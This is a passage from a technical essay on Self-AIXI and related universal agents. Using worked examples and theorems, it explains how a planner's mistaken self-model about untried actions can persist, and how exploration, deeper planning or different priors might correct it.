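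The swimmer could fix this problem by planning sequentially, because then what a jump revealed about its character would not affect the value of jumping. The agents facing the bills and the bridge each have only one choice to make, so planning further ahead would not help them.

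## Why experience may never correct the forecast

A swimmer that stays ashore because it expects to sink gets no evidence about what it would do in the water. Even if its beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give its actual policy some positive probability, its forecasts are guaranteed to become accurate only along the history that its own behaviour produces, and that history never includes entering the water.

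### What Bayesian learning guarantees

Suppose the self-model ζ is a mixture that gives the agent's real policy π a prior weight of w. The mixture's probability for any sequence of actions includes the share that π contributes, so for any given percepts

$$\zeta(a_1\dots a_n)\ge w\,\pi(a_1\dots a_n)$$

If π always selects one definite action and w is 0.001, the probabilities the self-model assigns to the actions the agent takes always multiply to at least 0.001. Ten probabilities of 0.5 or less would multiply to less than that, so the self-model can give the agent's next action a probability of 0.5 or less at most nine times, however long the agent runs. Meulemans and colleagues state the general result that the total prediction loss along the true history is at most −log w.

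The inequality does not constrain what the self-model predicts after an action the agent never takes. If π gives jumping a probability of 0, the right side is 0 for every sequence that begins with a jump, so the inequality holds whatever the self-model predicts the agent would do in the water.

Suppose the swimmer faces the same crossing every morning and considers only that morning's outcome. Arriving is worth 1, staying 0.5 and drowning 0. Its real policy is to stay ashore every day, but to swim if it is in the water. The mixture contains this policy and two others. A "bold" policy jumps with probability 0.5 and then swims, while a "timid" policy jumps with probability 0.1 and then sinks. The bold policy starts with 0.15 of the weight these two share, and the timid policy with 0.85.

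On the evidential reading, the real policy drops out because it never jumps, so the forecast of swimming after a jump is

$$\frac{0.15\times0.5}{0.15\times0.5+0.85\times0.1}\approx0.47$$

This is below 0.5, so the swimmer stays. Staying is also evidence about its policy, since each morning ashore multiplies the bold policy's weight by 0.5 and the timid one's by 0.9, before rescaling. The forecast of swimming falls to 0.33 after one morning, 0.21 after two and about 0.002 after ten. Meanwhile, the weight on the real policy approaches 1, and the swimmer becomes almost perfect at predicting that it will stay at home tomorrow. The one forecast that matters for the decision gets worse, even as the predictions the theorem covers improve.

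If the bold and timid policies stayed ashore equally often, the forecast would never change from its starting value. Only time in the water could raise it, for instance after an occasional random jump.

### A choice between up and down

The swimmer example used only three hand-picked policies. Catt and colleagues conjectured that, for any reasonable class of policies, forecasts about untried actions would be good enough. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this in November 2025, using a prior that covers every computable policy and satisfies the grain-of-truth condition.

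In their counterexample, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, "up" and "down". The reward depends only on the actions so far. The simplest rule that fits the steps of their proof is:

- Up pays R as long as the agent has never played down, and 0 after that.
- Down pays 1 if the agent also played down at each of the previous k steps, and 0 otherwise.

Here k is the number of actions the planner optimises, so the environment is fitted to the planner. It is convenient to multiply all values by 1 − γ, which makes a reward of 1 at every step worth exactly 1. Playing up forever is then worth R. Playing down forever pays nothing for k steps and 1 at every step after that, which is worth γᵏ. Meulemans and colleagues choose R between γᵏ⁺¹ and γᵏ, so down is the better choice, though not by much. With γ = 0.9, the numbers could be:

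| | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted range for R | 0.81 to 0.9 | 0.729 to 0.81 |
| R in this example | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Rewards for up forever | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, … | 0.77, 0.77, 0.77, … |
| Rewards for down forever | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 0, 1, 1, … |
| Rewards for k downs, then up forever | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0, 0, 0, 0, … |
| Value of up forever | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Value of down forever | 0.9 | 0.81 |
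| Value of k downs, then up forever | 0 | 0 |

A sequential planner plays down from the start and soon collects 1 at every step.

The k-step planner's self-model predicts up when the agent has played nothing but up and after it has played down k times in a row. With k = 1, the planner values up at about 0.85. Down gives no immediate reward, and the self-model predicts that the agent will then return to up, which will never give a reward again. The planner therefore plays up, as its self-model predicted, and faces the same comparison at the next step.

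With k = 2, the planner can choose two downs in a row, but neither gives a reward. The third down would be the first to give a reward of 1, but for that action the planner relies on its self-model, which predicts up. For any k, the first reward for playing down comes one step after the last action the planner optimises.

A two-step planner might also consider playing down and then up. The construction doesn't specify what the self-model predicts after that, so the proof uses an upper bound on the plan's value. The planner forecasts that any plan beginning with down earns nothing for k + 1 steps. Even if the plan earned 1 at every later step, it would be worth only γᵏ⁺¹. For k = 2 that is 0.729, less than the 0.77 that up is worth. This is why R has to be above γᵏ⁺¹.

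Suppose k = 1 and somebody forces the planner to play down once. Playing down again then gives an immediate reward of 1, which adds 0.1 to the value after multiplying by 1 − γ. Playing up gives no reward now and, according to the self-model, none later. The planner therefore plays down again, although its self-model gave this almost no probability. Its model of the environment was nearly exact throughout, so it could accurately predict the reward from a run of downs. In the long run it receives 0.85 per step when it could have received 1.

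The danger the agent avoids is partly real, because playing down even once forfeits R for good. An agent that would in fact return to up afterwards should therefore never play down. As with the crossing, the run of downs is worth starting only if the agent will finish it.

Optimising one more action may not fix this. Suppose the self-model predicts up at every history, and a planner that optimises m actions faces the k = 1 environment. If it plays down m times, it expects a reward of 1 from the second step to the m-th and nothing afterwards, which is worth 0.9 − 0.9ᵐ. This exceeds 0.85 only when m is at least 29. A deep enough planner therefore avoids the problem in this environment, but for every fixed depth, some other environment requires a greater one.

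### How the prior protects the forecast

The self-model has to keep predicting up even after the agent has taken an action that the policy "always up" rules out. A strong initial belief in "always up" isn't enough, because that policy gives down a probability of 0. A single down would refute it, and the forecast would then depend only on the other policies in the mixture.

Meulemans and colleagues arrange this through the choice of a reference machine. A universal prior favours hypotheses with short descriptions, and the reference machine is the universal computer that fixes the language of those descriptions. A policy can have a short code on one machine and a long code on another, and the definition of the prior permits any universal machine. Theirs works as follows:

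1. It reserves very short codes, of 1, 2, 3 and more bits, for programs that all describe both the policy "always up" and the true environment. The programs differ only in useless padding. Twelve of them are enough for the numbers in the table, and together they have a weight of at least 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/4096, or 0.9998.
2. Each remaining program M has a modified version. It copies M's actions until there have been k downs in a row, and then plays up forever. Unless M is already a modified program, the machine gives the new version a code at least eleven bits shorter than M's, and so at least 2¹¹ = 2,048 times the weight.
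3. The machine can still run every program, so every computable policy keeps a positive weight.

With k = 1, a planner that considers down must predict its next action. The twelve programs are ruled out because they would never have played down. Every other program that might have played down has a modified version that was equally likely to play down and then plays up. Each modified version has at least 2,048 times the weight of the original, so the self-model assigns up a probability above 0.999.

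The agent's actual history gives it nothing to correct, because the self-model predicts up with near certainty and the agent plays up. With a reflective oracle, the mixture contains the agent's own policy, including what that policy would do after a down. But the prior gives this policy so little weight that it has no influence on the forecast after down, which the agent never plays.

The theorem covers Self-AIXI, for which k is 1, and agents that keep a single mixture over universes. The proof for these agents is longer because each program describes the agent and its surroundings together. It needs a further modification that replaces a program's percepts with those of the true environment, and it must keep both kinds of modified program short at once. Meulemans and colleagues note that Wyeth concurrently indicated, without a rigorous proof, that Self-AIXI can fail to converge to AIXI.

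### How much depends on the machine

The theorem shows that a bad reference machine exists for each k. It doesn't show that a machine resembling an ordinary programming language would produce such a self-model, or how common bad machines are. The machine in the proof is highly contrived. Its builder must know the environment and the planning depth in advance, and must give programs with an extra rule shorter codes than the same programs without it.

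The result still rules out a guarantee that one-step planners with universal priors always come to behave like AIXI, so a convergence theorem has to assume more about the prior or change the agent. The example of the bold and timid policies shows that an agent can get stuck even without an elaborate construction, if its starting weights favor the wrong policy. Whether a natural universal prior would do this in realistic problems is an open question.

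The choice of universal Turing machine matters much less for pure prediction than for planning. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that changing the machine alters the number of errors a universal predictor makes on a computable sequence by at most a constant. A weather forecaster with a bad prior sees tomorrow's weather whatever she predicted, but a planner's forecasts determine what it does, and therefore which forecasts it gets to check. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no comparable protection against a bad choice of machine.

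### AIXI and the fear of hell

Their proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior, and Meulemans and colleagues built their counterexample on the same idea. It starts with any computable policy, such as staying ashore forever, and any universal mixture ξ. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever deviates, ν pays 0 at every later step, which they call "hell". They then form a new mixture:

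$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal prior, because every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight. While the agent follows the policy, each percept has the same probability under ν as under ξ, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights at 1 to ε.

With values between 0 and 1, deviating is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so the agent values it at no more than ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.09 if ε is 0.1. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy unless it expects 0.1 or less from doing so. An AIXI that expects 0.5 from staying ashore will never enter the water.

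For any computable policy and any margin, however small, Leike and Hutter construct a prior with which AIXI's value stays within that margin of the policy's value in every environment. This holds even for terrible policies, so with some priors AIXI does about as badly as an agent that does nothing.

The up-and-down planner is mistaken about itself, so it could in principle correct its error by examining its own decision rule. An AIXI that wrongly fears hell is mistaken about the world, like the swimmer that feared a current, and examining its own program would not tell it whether hell exists. If hell does exist, trying the feared action even once is ruinous, so it is hard to say in general how much fear of an untested action is too much.

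### People who never test their self-control

A person can also avoid the situations that would show how well she controls herself. In *Learning Self-Control*, S. Nageeb Ali (2011) models someone who must choose a restaurant before knowing how she will feel that evening. One restaurant serves only fish, which is usually better for her. The other also serves steak, which is sometimes the better choice but tempts her too often. If she always goes to the fish restaurant, she never learns whether she could have resisted the steak.

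Ali models a person as a forward-looking Planner, who decides how much choice to allow, and a short-sighted Doer, who then chooses from the options that remain. The Planner doesn't know how strongly temptation affects the Doer and has to infer it from the Doer's behaviour.

In his simplest version, the activity is something like exercise, with a benefit b and a cost that varies randomly between 0 and 1 from day to day. The Planner wants to exercise whenever the cost is below b, but the Doer exercises only when it is below θb, where θ measures self-control. The Planner can either commit to exercising whatever the cost or leave the decision to the Doer.

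Suppose b is 0.75 and the Doer is either strong, with θ = 1, or weak, with θ = 0.5. The average values are:

| Planner's choice | Strong Doer | Weak Doer |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to exercising | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Leave the choice open | 0.281 | 0.211 |

A Planner concerned only with today leaves the choice open if the Doer is strong with probability above 0.56. Suppose the Doer is strong and the Planner starts at 0.7. On a quarter of days the cost is above 0.75, and the Doer rightly skips the exercise, but the Planner sees only that the Doer skipped it. A weak Doer would skip on 62.5 per cent of days, so one skipped day lowers the Planner's probability of a strong Doer from 0.7 to 0.48, which is below 0.56, and the Planner commits the next day. Commitment overrides the Doer, so the Planner gets no further evidence and commits every day from then on. The probability that the Planner stops learning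 in this way after the first day is 0.25.

A Planner who cares about the future will experiment for longer, because what she learns helps her later. Ali proves that this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If she starts by leaving the choice open and is less than perfectly patient, she always has some chance of permanently committing a strong Doer. The expected loss shrinks to zero as she approaches perfect patience.

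The opposite mistake, overrating the Doer, can't last. A Planner who makes it leaves the choice open, sees too many skipped days and eventually commits, which is the right choice with a weak Doer. Ali connects the lasting error, underrating the Doer, to a view among psychologists that obsessions and rigid habits can come from a false belief that one would otherwise lose control.

Ali's Planner may start out optimistic and lose confidence after an unlucky run of evidence, whereas the up-and-down planner never gets any evidence about what it would do after a down. Some of her distrust may also be warranted, since a weak Doer does give in too often. In both cases, however, the agent stops producing the observations that could change its mind.

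### Ali's condition for full learning

Whether the Planner recovers from a wrong forecast depends on the commitments available to her. Ali's condition, "full commitment distinguishability", concerns two kinds of Doer: those a fully informed Planner would bind completely, and those to whom she would leave some choice. For almost every Doer of the first kind and every Doer of the second, there must be a commitment that fixes what the first does in all circumstances but leaves the second some freedom. The condition also holds if a fully informed Planner would never bind any Doer completely.

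Ali proves that, under this condition, the Planner's payoffs eventually match those of someone who knew the Doer's type from the start, however patient she is and for any prior that covers every type. Her beliefs need not become exactly right. In the main versions of his model, the condition is also necessary, because without it a Planner with any level of patience short of perfect may stop learning too early under some priors. The exercise example fails the condition because committing the weak Doer to exercise also commits the strong one.

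A partial commitment can correct the forecast. In Ali's model, the Planner can pay a deposit and get a prize back on days when the Doer exercises. For the weak Doer in the example, the best prize is 0.375, which raises the highest cost at which he will exercise from 0.375 to 0.75, the cutoff the Planner wants. With a deposit of 0.28, he gets back on average what he pays in. A strong Doer would exercise every day under the same contract, so ten days without a skip would multiply the odds that the Doer is strong by about 18, even if the Planner had been nearly certain that he was weak.

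Experience can similarly correct the forecast when people save money. Someone who puts part of her wealth into assets she can't easily sell guarantees a minimum level of saving but can still save more. Ali shows that his condition holds in a standard model of such saving, so people tempted to overspend eventually choose their commitments as if they knew how strong the temptation was.

He also suggests a test for people who commit themselves completely, since their commitment alone doesn't show whether they need it. The test offers them a temporary subsidy for a looser commitment. If their choices stay changed after the subsidy ends, they hadn't learned enough before it.

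Game theorists would say such a person is in a self-confirming equilibrium. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined this in 1993 as a state in which each player does what is best given her beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything she observes. Her beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if she acted differently. Some of these equilibria survive only because a player gives the truth a probability of zero. Ali shows that requiring a grain of truth, meaning that players give the truth some positive probability, removes the bad equilibria in his model if the distinguishability condition holds. If the condition fails, bad equilibria remain even when players meet this requirement.

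The swimmer could test itself with little to lose if it had a rope. Suppose the rope would pull it back to shore if it sank, an outcome worth 0.45. A swimmer that gives itself a 0.4 chance of swimming then values jumping at 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.67, more than the 0.5 it gets by staying. It jumps, finds that it swims, and raises its forecast. The up-and-down planner has no such safeguard, because it loses R forever with its first down.

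## Conditions under which the forecast comes right

The up-and-down planner predicted its own history almost perfectly and still did worse than it could have, because its forecast was wrong about an action it never took. Any guarantee against mistaken self-distrust therefore has to cover histories the agent never enters.

### An exact self-model

Suppose the self-model ζ matches the agent's real policy at every history, reached or not. The agent always takes an action with the highest value under ζ, and ζ predicts that it will. The average in the one-step planner's formula then covers only the best actions, so it equals a maximum:

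$$V^{\zeta}(h)=\sum_a\zeta(a\mid h)\,Q^{\zeta}(h,a)=\max_a Q^{\zeta}(h,a)=\max_a\mathbb{E}_e\left[r+\gamma V^{\zeta}(hae)\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation for optimal values, which V* also satisfies. To see that V^ζ and V* must be equal, let G be the largest amount by which V* exceeds V^ζ at any history. Both are maxima over the same actions, and after any action they differ by at most γG. V* therefore exceeds V^ζ by at most γG at every history, so G ≤ γG. Since γ is below 1, G is 0 and the agent's policy is optimal.

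Wyeth gets the same result by writing out the maxima to any finite depth. He notes that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute implicitly relied on this reasoning when they built a version of AIXI with reflective oracles.

The argument fails if the self-model is wrong at even one relevant history. A swimmer that stays ashore may correctly predict that it will. But its self-model for when it is in the water still averages over swimming and sinking, whereas its real policy would take the action with the higher value.

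Small errors do little harm if they are small at every history. Let values lie between 0 and 1, as they do after multiplying by 1 − γ, and suppose the self-model always gives at least 1 − δ to the action the agent would really take. Then V^ζ falls short of the best action-value by at most δ at each history. The argument above now gives G ≤ δ + γG, so

$$V^{*}(h)-V^{\zeta}(h)\le\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

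The real policy does at least as well as ζ, so the same bound applies to the agent's loss. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.1. If δ rises to 0.1, the bound becomes 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

### The convergence theorem for Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI doesn't start with an accurate self-model. Catt and colleagues set out to prove that it learns one good enough to match AIXI. Their main theorem is that, for every environment μ in the agent's class,

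$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_{\mu}\left[V^{*}_{\xi}(h)-V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h)\right]\to 0$$

Self-AIXI follows a policy π_S and has a mixture ξ over environments. As the history h that π_S produces in environment μ grows, the expected gap between AIXI's value and Self-AIXI's value, both calculated from ξ, goes to zero.

The proof has three steps:

1. If π_S is in the agent's policy class, the self-model's forecasts converge to the truth along the agent's own history. The measure of error is the total variation distance D, the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to any event.
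2. The values of two policies can't differ by more than D. The best action-value under ζ lies between the value of following ζ and the value of following π_S, so it too comes within D of the value of following ζ. Call this difference the one-step gap.
3. A lemma turns a small one-step gap into a small gap from the optimum, provided that the agent is what Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy".

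The up-and-down planner passes the first two steps because it predicts up, plays up, and sees no single action as better. The result therefore depends on the condition in the third step.

Let Δ(h) be the amount by which the self-model undervalues a history, V*(h) − V^ζ(h), with both values calculated in ξ. As the proof uses it, the condition is that from some time onward

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\right]\le(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(hae)\right],\qquad 1+\alpha<\frac1\gamma$$

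On the right, a is the action the agent takes, and on the left it is whichever action leads to the greatest undervaluation. The self-model may undervalue the histories the agent avoids only slightly more than those it enters, by at most about 11 per cent when γ = 0.9.

If the one-step gap is below β on average, the undervaluation now is below β plus γ times the undervaluation after the worst action. The condition replaces that last quantity with (1 + α) times the undervaluation on the agent's own path. The result is

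$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(h)\right]<\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the average undervaluation is less than about 18β, and it vanishes as β does.

In the up-and-down example with k = 1, the self-model undervalues the all-up history by 0.05, since playing down would be worth 0.9 and the self-model predicts 0.85. After one down, the agent could earn 1 at every step, but the self-model predicts almost nothing. The undervaluation there is about 1, which is 20 times as large, while the condition allows it to be only 1.11 times as large.

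Two further theorems need additional assumptions. To show that Self-AIXI earns as much as AIXI in the true environment, not just according to ξ, Catt and colleagues assume that ξ comes to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI took over. To show that Self-AIXI becomes optimal wherever some policy could learn to be optimal, they assume that the self-model's value eventually comes close to or exceeds that policy's value. They did not find any interesting classes of environments and policies that satisfy the second set of assumptions.

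### How much the assumption takes for granted

Wyeth objects that the off-policy condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". In the sink-or-swim example, he says, the condition amounts to an obscure way of building in the knowledge that the agent would swim if it jumped, even though it never has.

The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. It does allow the self-model to undervalue all histories by any amount at the start, and the agent still has to learn from its own behaviour. But the open question was whether forecasts about untried actions would improve along with the others, and the condition requires them to be almost as good. The agent can't check from experience whether the condition holds, because Δ depends on what it could earn after actions it doesn't take.

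The proof also requires, in its first step, that π_S be in the policy class, and Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class that contains it. In one version of their result, a program can approximate the environment mixture's probabilities to any chosen precision. They consider this version less interesting because no procedure can list exactly the environments with this property. The other version avoids this problem by letting the environments consult the same oracle as the policies. Neither version addresses the off-policy condition, which Wyeth and colleagues call slightly unnatural. They point out that nobody had shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

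Meulemans and colleagues have since shown by counterexample that a grain of truth does not imply the condition. The theorem of Catt and colleagues is therefore best read as conditional. It specifies what kind of self-model would be good enough but does not show that Self-AIXI will have one.

### Trust placed in the prior

Wyeth tried to replace the condition with one that is easier to interpret. His agent has a single mixture ξ over joint histories of actions and percepts. One hypothesis in it is that the world is ψ and the agent follows π_S, the one-step policy it really has. Write this hypothesis as ψ^{π_S}. The agent has δ-self-trust if it gives the hypothesis a weight of at least 1 − δ:

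$$\xi\ge(1-\delta)\,\psi^{\pi_S}$$

Wyeth's theorem, as he first stated it, is that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if ψ is the true environment and is deterministic, an agent with δ-self-trust comes within ε of the optimum. A small enough doubt about itself would then reduce the agent's performance only slightly.

This result would be attractive because the agent only has to assume that it will keep choosing the action that looks best at each step, not that it will behave well. If the environment sometimes corrupts its actions, the agent can still learn this, because the hypothesis that it controls them starts with a weight below 1.

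The proof depends on a lemma that limits how far the agent can undervalue an action:

$$Q_{\xi}(a)\ge Q^{*}_{\psi}(a)-\varepsilon-T\delta$$

Here T is the number of steps after which the remaining rewards matter by less than ε. The argument runs as follows:

1. The trusted hypothesis has a weight of 1 − δ, so the agent's estimate for action a is at most δ below the value that a has under this hypothesis.
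2. Under this hypothesis, π_S will choose all later actions, and π_S always takes the action with the highest estimated value. So the value of the rest of the history can be written as a maximum over the next action, at a cost of another δ.
3. Repeating this for T steps gives a maximum at every step, as in the formula for optimal values.

Wyeth later added a note that the theorem is broken and marked the gap at the second step. The values that π_S maximises may be underestimates after an action that π_S would not take. Their maximum can then be far below the optimal value, so the expansion fails.

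The first step has the same weakness if the agent treats the action it is considering as evidence, as Wyeth's agent does. If π_S never takes that action, the trusted hypothesis gets no weight in the estimate, however much it had before.

The swimmer with two self-consistent states doesn't always value jumping as the lemma predicts. It assigns probability 0.99 to being a local optimiser, so δ is 0.01, and its crossing takes two actions. According to the lemma, it should value jumping at about 0.98 or more, but in its bad state it values jumping at 0 and stays. Reducing δ to a millionth doesn't help, so no δ guarantees a loss below 0.5. The swimmer considers only two hypotheses, while Wyeth's mixture includes every policy a program with the oracle could follow. But a prior that gave nearly all of the remaining weight to sinkers should lead to the same failure. Wyeth doesn't think the theorem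 is true as stated.

The earlier bound of δ/(1 − γ) still holds because it limits the agent's doubt at every history. Wyeth's condition limits only the agent's initial doubt, which can grow from 1 per cent to certainty after a single unexpected action.

Wyeth also claimed that self-trust has a "basin of attraction", meaning that an agent that starts with enough of it would keep it. In a world without randomness, percepts never provide evidence against the trusted hypothesis, but the agent's own choices can if it breaks ties at random. In the worst case, a tie provides about as many bits of evidence against the hypothesis as there are actions. With two actions, five ties could provide ten bits, enough to reduce odds of 999 to 1 to about even. He therefore assumes that one action is always strictly best when he claims that the agent remains near-optimal for all time. This part of the argument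 concerns the agent's actual history, where it can keep its trust while its forecast for the water is still wrong.

Wyeth suggests that a "cooperative" oracle might repair the theorem, though he had not studied the idea. A reflective oracle's answers only have to be consistent with each other, and the swimmer's two states show that more than one set of answers can be consistent. A cooperative oracle would be chosen from the consistent ones, presumably so that the swimmer jumps. No repaired proof seems to have appeared, and the next advance came from changing the agent instead of the oracle.

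### Occasional random actions

In February 2026, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee gave a proof for a modified Self-AIXI that doesn't need the off-policy condition. Their paper, *A Model-Free Universal AI*, is mainly about another agent, AIQI, which predicts its action-values directly without a model of the environment, but they also apply the same method to Self-AIXI with ε-greedy exploration. With probability 1 − τ the agent takes the action with the highest value under its self-model, and with probability τ it picks an action at random. Every action in the action set A therefore has a probability of at least τ/|A| at every history.

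The agent's prior must give positive weight to both the true environment and the agent's actual policy, including its random moves. If it does, the agent's forecasts of its whole future converge to the truth along its own history, and the error D eventually falls below any chosen β.

The new step extends this accuracy to actions the agent seldom takes. A forecast can't be nearly right about the future as a whole and badly wrong about a part of it that has a reasonable probability. If an action has probability p, the error in its predicted value is at most about 2β/p. With two actions and τ = 0.02, each action has a probability of at least 0.01, so β must be below 0.0005 to bring this error below 0.1. For a run of three unlikely actions, β has to be below 0.00000005. In general, Kim and Lee show that the error in the predicted values after n such actions, averaged over the percepts that might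 follow, is less than

$$2\beta\left(\frac{|A|}{\tau}\right)^{n}$$

For example, suppose the swimmer with the bold and timid policies now explores with τ = 0.02 and begins in the self-consistent state in which it chooses to stay. Its real policy jumps with probability 0.01 each morning, and after a jump it would swim with probability 0.99. Suppose also that the prior gives this policy a weight of 0.2 and divides the rest as before, with 0.12 for the bold policy and 0.68 for the timid one. On the first morning, the swimmer forecasts that it would swim after a jump with probability 0.48, so it stays.

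If no random jump occurs, the forecast falls to 0.07 by the tenth morning ashore, because staying is much stronger evidence against the bold policy than against the timid one. But the timid policy also implies more frequent jumps than the swimmer really makes, so it slowly loses weight to the real policy. After 38 mornings the forecast has climbed to 0.52, and the swimmer jumps on purpose. By then it has learned that it would jump only by accident, so a jump is no longer a sign of timidity. It has a 68 per cent chance of reaching this point without a random jump. If it jumps at random earlier, it will almost certainly swim, which refutes the timid policy at once.

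### From one good step to good behaviour

Accurate values make the one-step gap small even after unusual actions. Random moves leave a remainder of at most 2τ. Kim and Lee then have to show that the agent is close to the overall optimum, which is where Catt and colleagues needed their assumption. They use the inequality

$$V^{*}(h)-V^{\pi}(h)\le\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_e\left[V^{*}(ha'e)-V^{\pi}(ha'e)\right]+\left(\max_aQ^{\pi}(h,a)-V^{\pi}(h)\right)$$

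Here π is the agent's real policy and a′ is the action whose value under π falls furthest below its optimal value. The last bracket is the one-step gap. The other term is the agent's shortfall after a′, which it may rarely take.

Catt and colleagues assumed a limit on the corresponding term. Kim and Lee apply the inequality again at the history that follows a′, then at the one after that. Each application multiplies the remaining shortfall by γ, so after L steps it contributes at most γᴸ. The one-step gaps along this path add up, but exploration has made them small. For Self-AIXI, the total shortfall is less than

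$$\gamma^{L}+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\gamma^{l}\left[4\beta\left(\frac{|A|}{\tau}\right)^{l+1}+2\tau\right]$$

For any fixed L, β falls towards 0 as the agent learns. Since L can be arbitrarily large, the long-run shortfall is at most 2τ/(1 − γ), which is 0.02 when γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.001.

Convergence may be extremely slow. With these numbers and two actions, bringing γᴸ down to 0.01 takes 44 steps, and the terms containing β add up to less than 0.01 only when β is below about 10⁻¹⁴⁶. These figures are for the worst case over all environments, and the swimmer needed only a few weeks. But the theorem gives no useful estimate of how long an agent will keep distrusting itself.

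The result is consistent with the up-and-down counterexample, which concerns planners that always take the highest-valued action. Such a planner never plays down, so nothing limits its error about what would happen if it did. With τ = 0.02, a planner that preferred up would still play down once in a hundred steps on average. In the version with k = 1, another down would then bring an immediate reward, so the planner would normally play it. That second down refutes all the modified programs that supported the forecast, since each of them plays up forever after the first down.

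### Learning from another agent's record

Exploration corrects the forecast only if the agent learns from its own behaviour. Kim and Lee prove this for AIQI with an environment that repeats a short task. The smallest version has two steps, with the reward at the end. A correct start followed by a correct finish earns 1, a correct start followed by any other action earns 0, and any other start earns 0.3.

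Suppose AIQI observes a different policy doing this task for a long time, and this policy finishes correctly after only 15 per cent of its correct starts. AIQI learns that a correct start is worth 0.15 on average and any other start is worth 0.3. The 0.15 estimate reflects the other policy's mistakes, so when AIQI takes over, it avoids the correct start even though it would have gone on to finish the task correctly.

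AIXI wouldn't make this error. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy can learn to act optimally from a given record, AIXI can too, whoever produced the record. AIXI uses the record only to learn how the environment responds, and plans its own actions. Kim and Lee state their negative result for AIQI and not for Self-AIXI, but a self-model trained on another agent's actions would presumably have the same fault.

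The experiments of Catt and colleagues also included exploration, which the Self-AIXI in their theorems lacks. At step t, both programs they compared acted at random with probability 0.2 × 0.999ᵗ, or about 200 times in a run of 10,000 steps. The self-predicting program also searched ahead with 500 simulations per move, using its self-model to predict its choices within them. Its good scores, from one run in each environment, show that self-prediction can help a planner that explores and searches, but not whether a pure one-step planner would escape mistaken self-distrust without exploration or search.

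### Choosing between the remedies

| Change to the agent | Effect on mistaken self-distrust | Can it still foresee real lapses? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | removes it in the long run, up to an error set by τ | yes | a random move may be fatal |
| Planning k steps | limits the loss to γᵏ | only after the first k actions | search grows exponentially with k |
| Full sequential planning | removes it | no | search, and repeated real accidents |
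| Prior that favours self-trust | depends on what it predicts after untried actions | yes | the designer must supply it |
| Cooperative oracle | unproven | presumably | no worked-out theory |

Random exploration has the strongest theorem, but the theorem's standard of success, asymptotic optimality, does not measure this method's main danger. It compares the agent with the best policy from the history the agent has reached. If the swimmer has drowned for good, even the best policy earns nothing, so the swimmer counts as optimal despite the reward it lost by drowning.

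With τ = 0.02, a swimmer that crosses every morning sinks by accident on 1 per cent of its crossings. If drowning is permanent, it has an even chance of surviving 69 crossings. Without exploration, it would always cross safely. Catt and colleagues, citing work by Michael Cohen and others, say that agents which meet the stricter standards of asymptotic optimality "die with certainty". They chose to compare Self-AIXI with AIXI partly for this reason.

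Lowering the exploration rate reduces the danger per step but doesn't remove it, and it slows learning. Turning exploration off after a while protects the agent from then on, but the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may meet a new situation where it has never tested itself. Kim and Lee suggest studying more careful kinds of exploration, such as seeking out informative actions.

Thompson sampling, which Wyeth and colleagues use for agents playing unknown games, explores less haphazardly. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment over a long stretch, and then draws again. An agent that gives calm water a probability of 0.4 would jump on about 40 per cent of its draws and then swim, because it follows a whole plan. The probability that such an agent is acting close to optimally approaches 1. But it has to compute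 optimal policies, which requires sequential planning, and it too will sometimes risk its life by jumping on the assumption that the water is calm. Catt and colleagues mention a sampling version of Self-AIXI as future work.

Planning further ahead reduces the most a planner can lose through errors in its self-model, although for every depth k there is an environment in which the k-step planner does worse than it could. Each optimised step multiplies the effect of those errors by γ, so a planner with a correct environment model and full control of its actions loses at most γᵏ. In the up-and-down environments it loses less than γᵏ(1 − γ), because up is worth more than γᵏ⁺¹. For γ = 0.9, a depth of 44 brings the general bound below 0.01, but with four actions and ten percepts, a search that deep would cover about 10⁷⁰ histories.

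Full sequential planning removes the forecast from the decision. It suits an agent whose choices reliably take effect. When they don't, the agent repeats its accidents, as the robot in the radioactive room did. A k-step planner has a milder form of this problem, because it can foresee possible corruption only in the steps after those it optimises.

A prior that favours self-trust requires no random moves or extra search, but the designer has to know what to put in it. Giving the agent's real policy a high weight isn't enough, as the swimmer's bad state shows, because the prior has to keep predicting good behaviour after actions the agent would never take. One way might be to give weight to a policy that usually picks the best action but occasionally picks at random, even if the agent itself never does. The agent could then explain a jump as a random choice. No theorem covers this idea, and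 the weight would have to be large enough to outweigh every hypothesis on which the jump is a sign of bad behaviour later.

Wyeth finds adjusting the weights in this way clumsy. He would prefer to build in the knowledge as logical statements, and he mentions a method by Hutter and others for assigning probabilities to such statements, though no computer could carry it out in full. An agent that knew its own decision rule in this logical form could in principle conclude, while still on the shore, that it would swim.

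## Trusting a future self that one cannot simulate

The swimmer's later choice is easy to predict because it only involves comparing swimming with sinking. Many later choices are too hard to predict this way. Someone driving to a new city plans her route but not every small movement, and trusts that she will manage the rest when the time comes. Demski and Garrabrant, who give this example, call this kind of trust Vingean reflection. An agent should be able to trust its future self to apply its intelligence to the agent's goals, even if the agent can't predict exactly what that future self will do.

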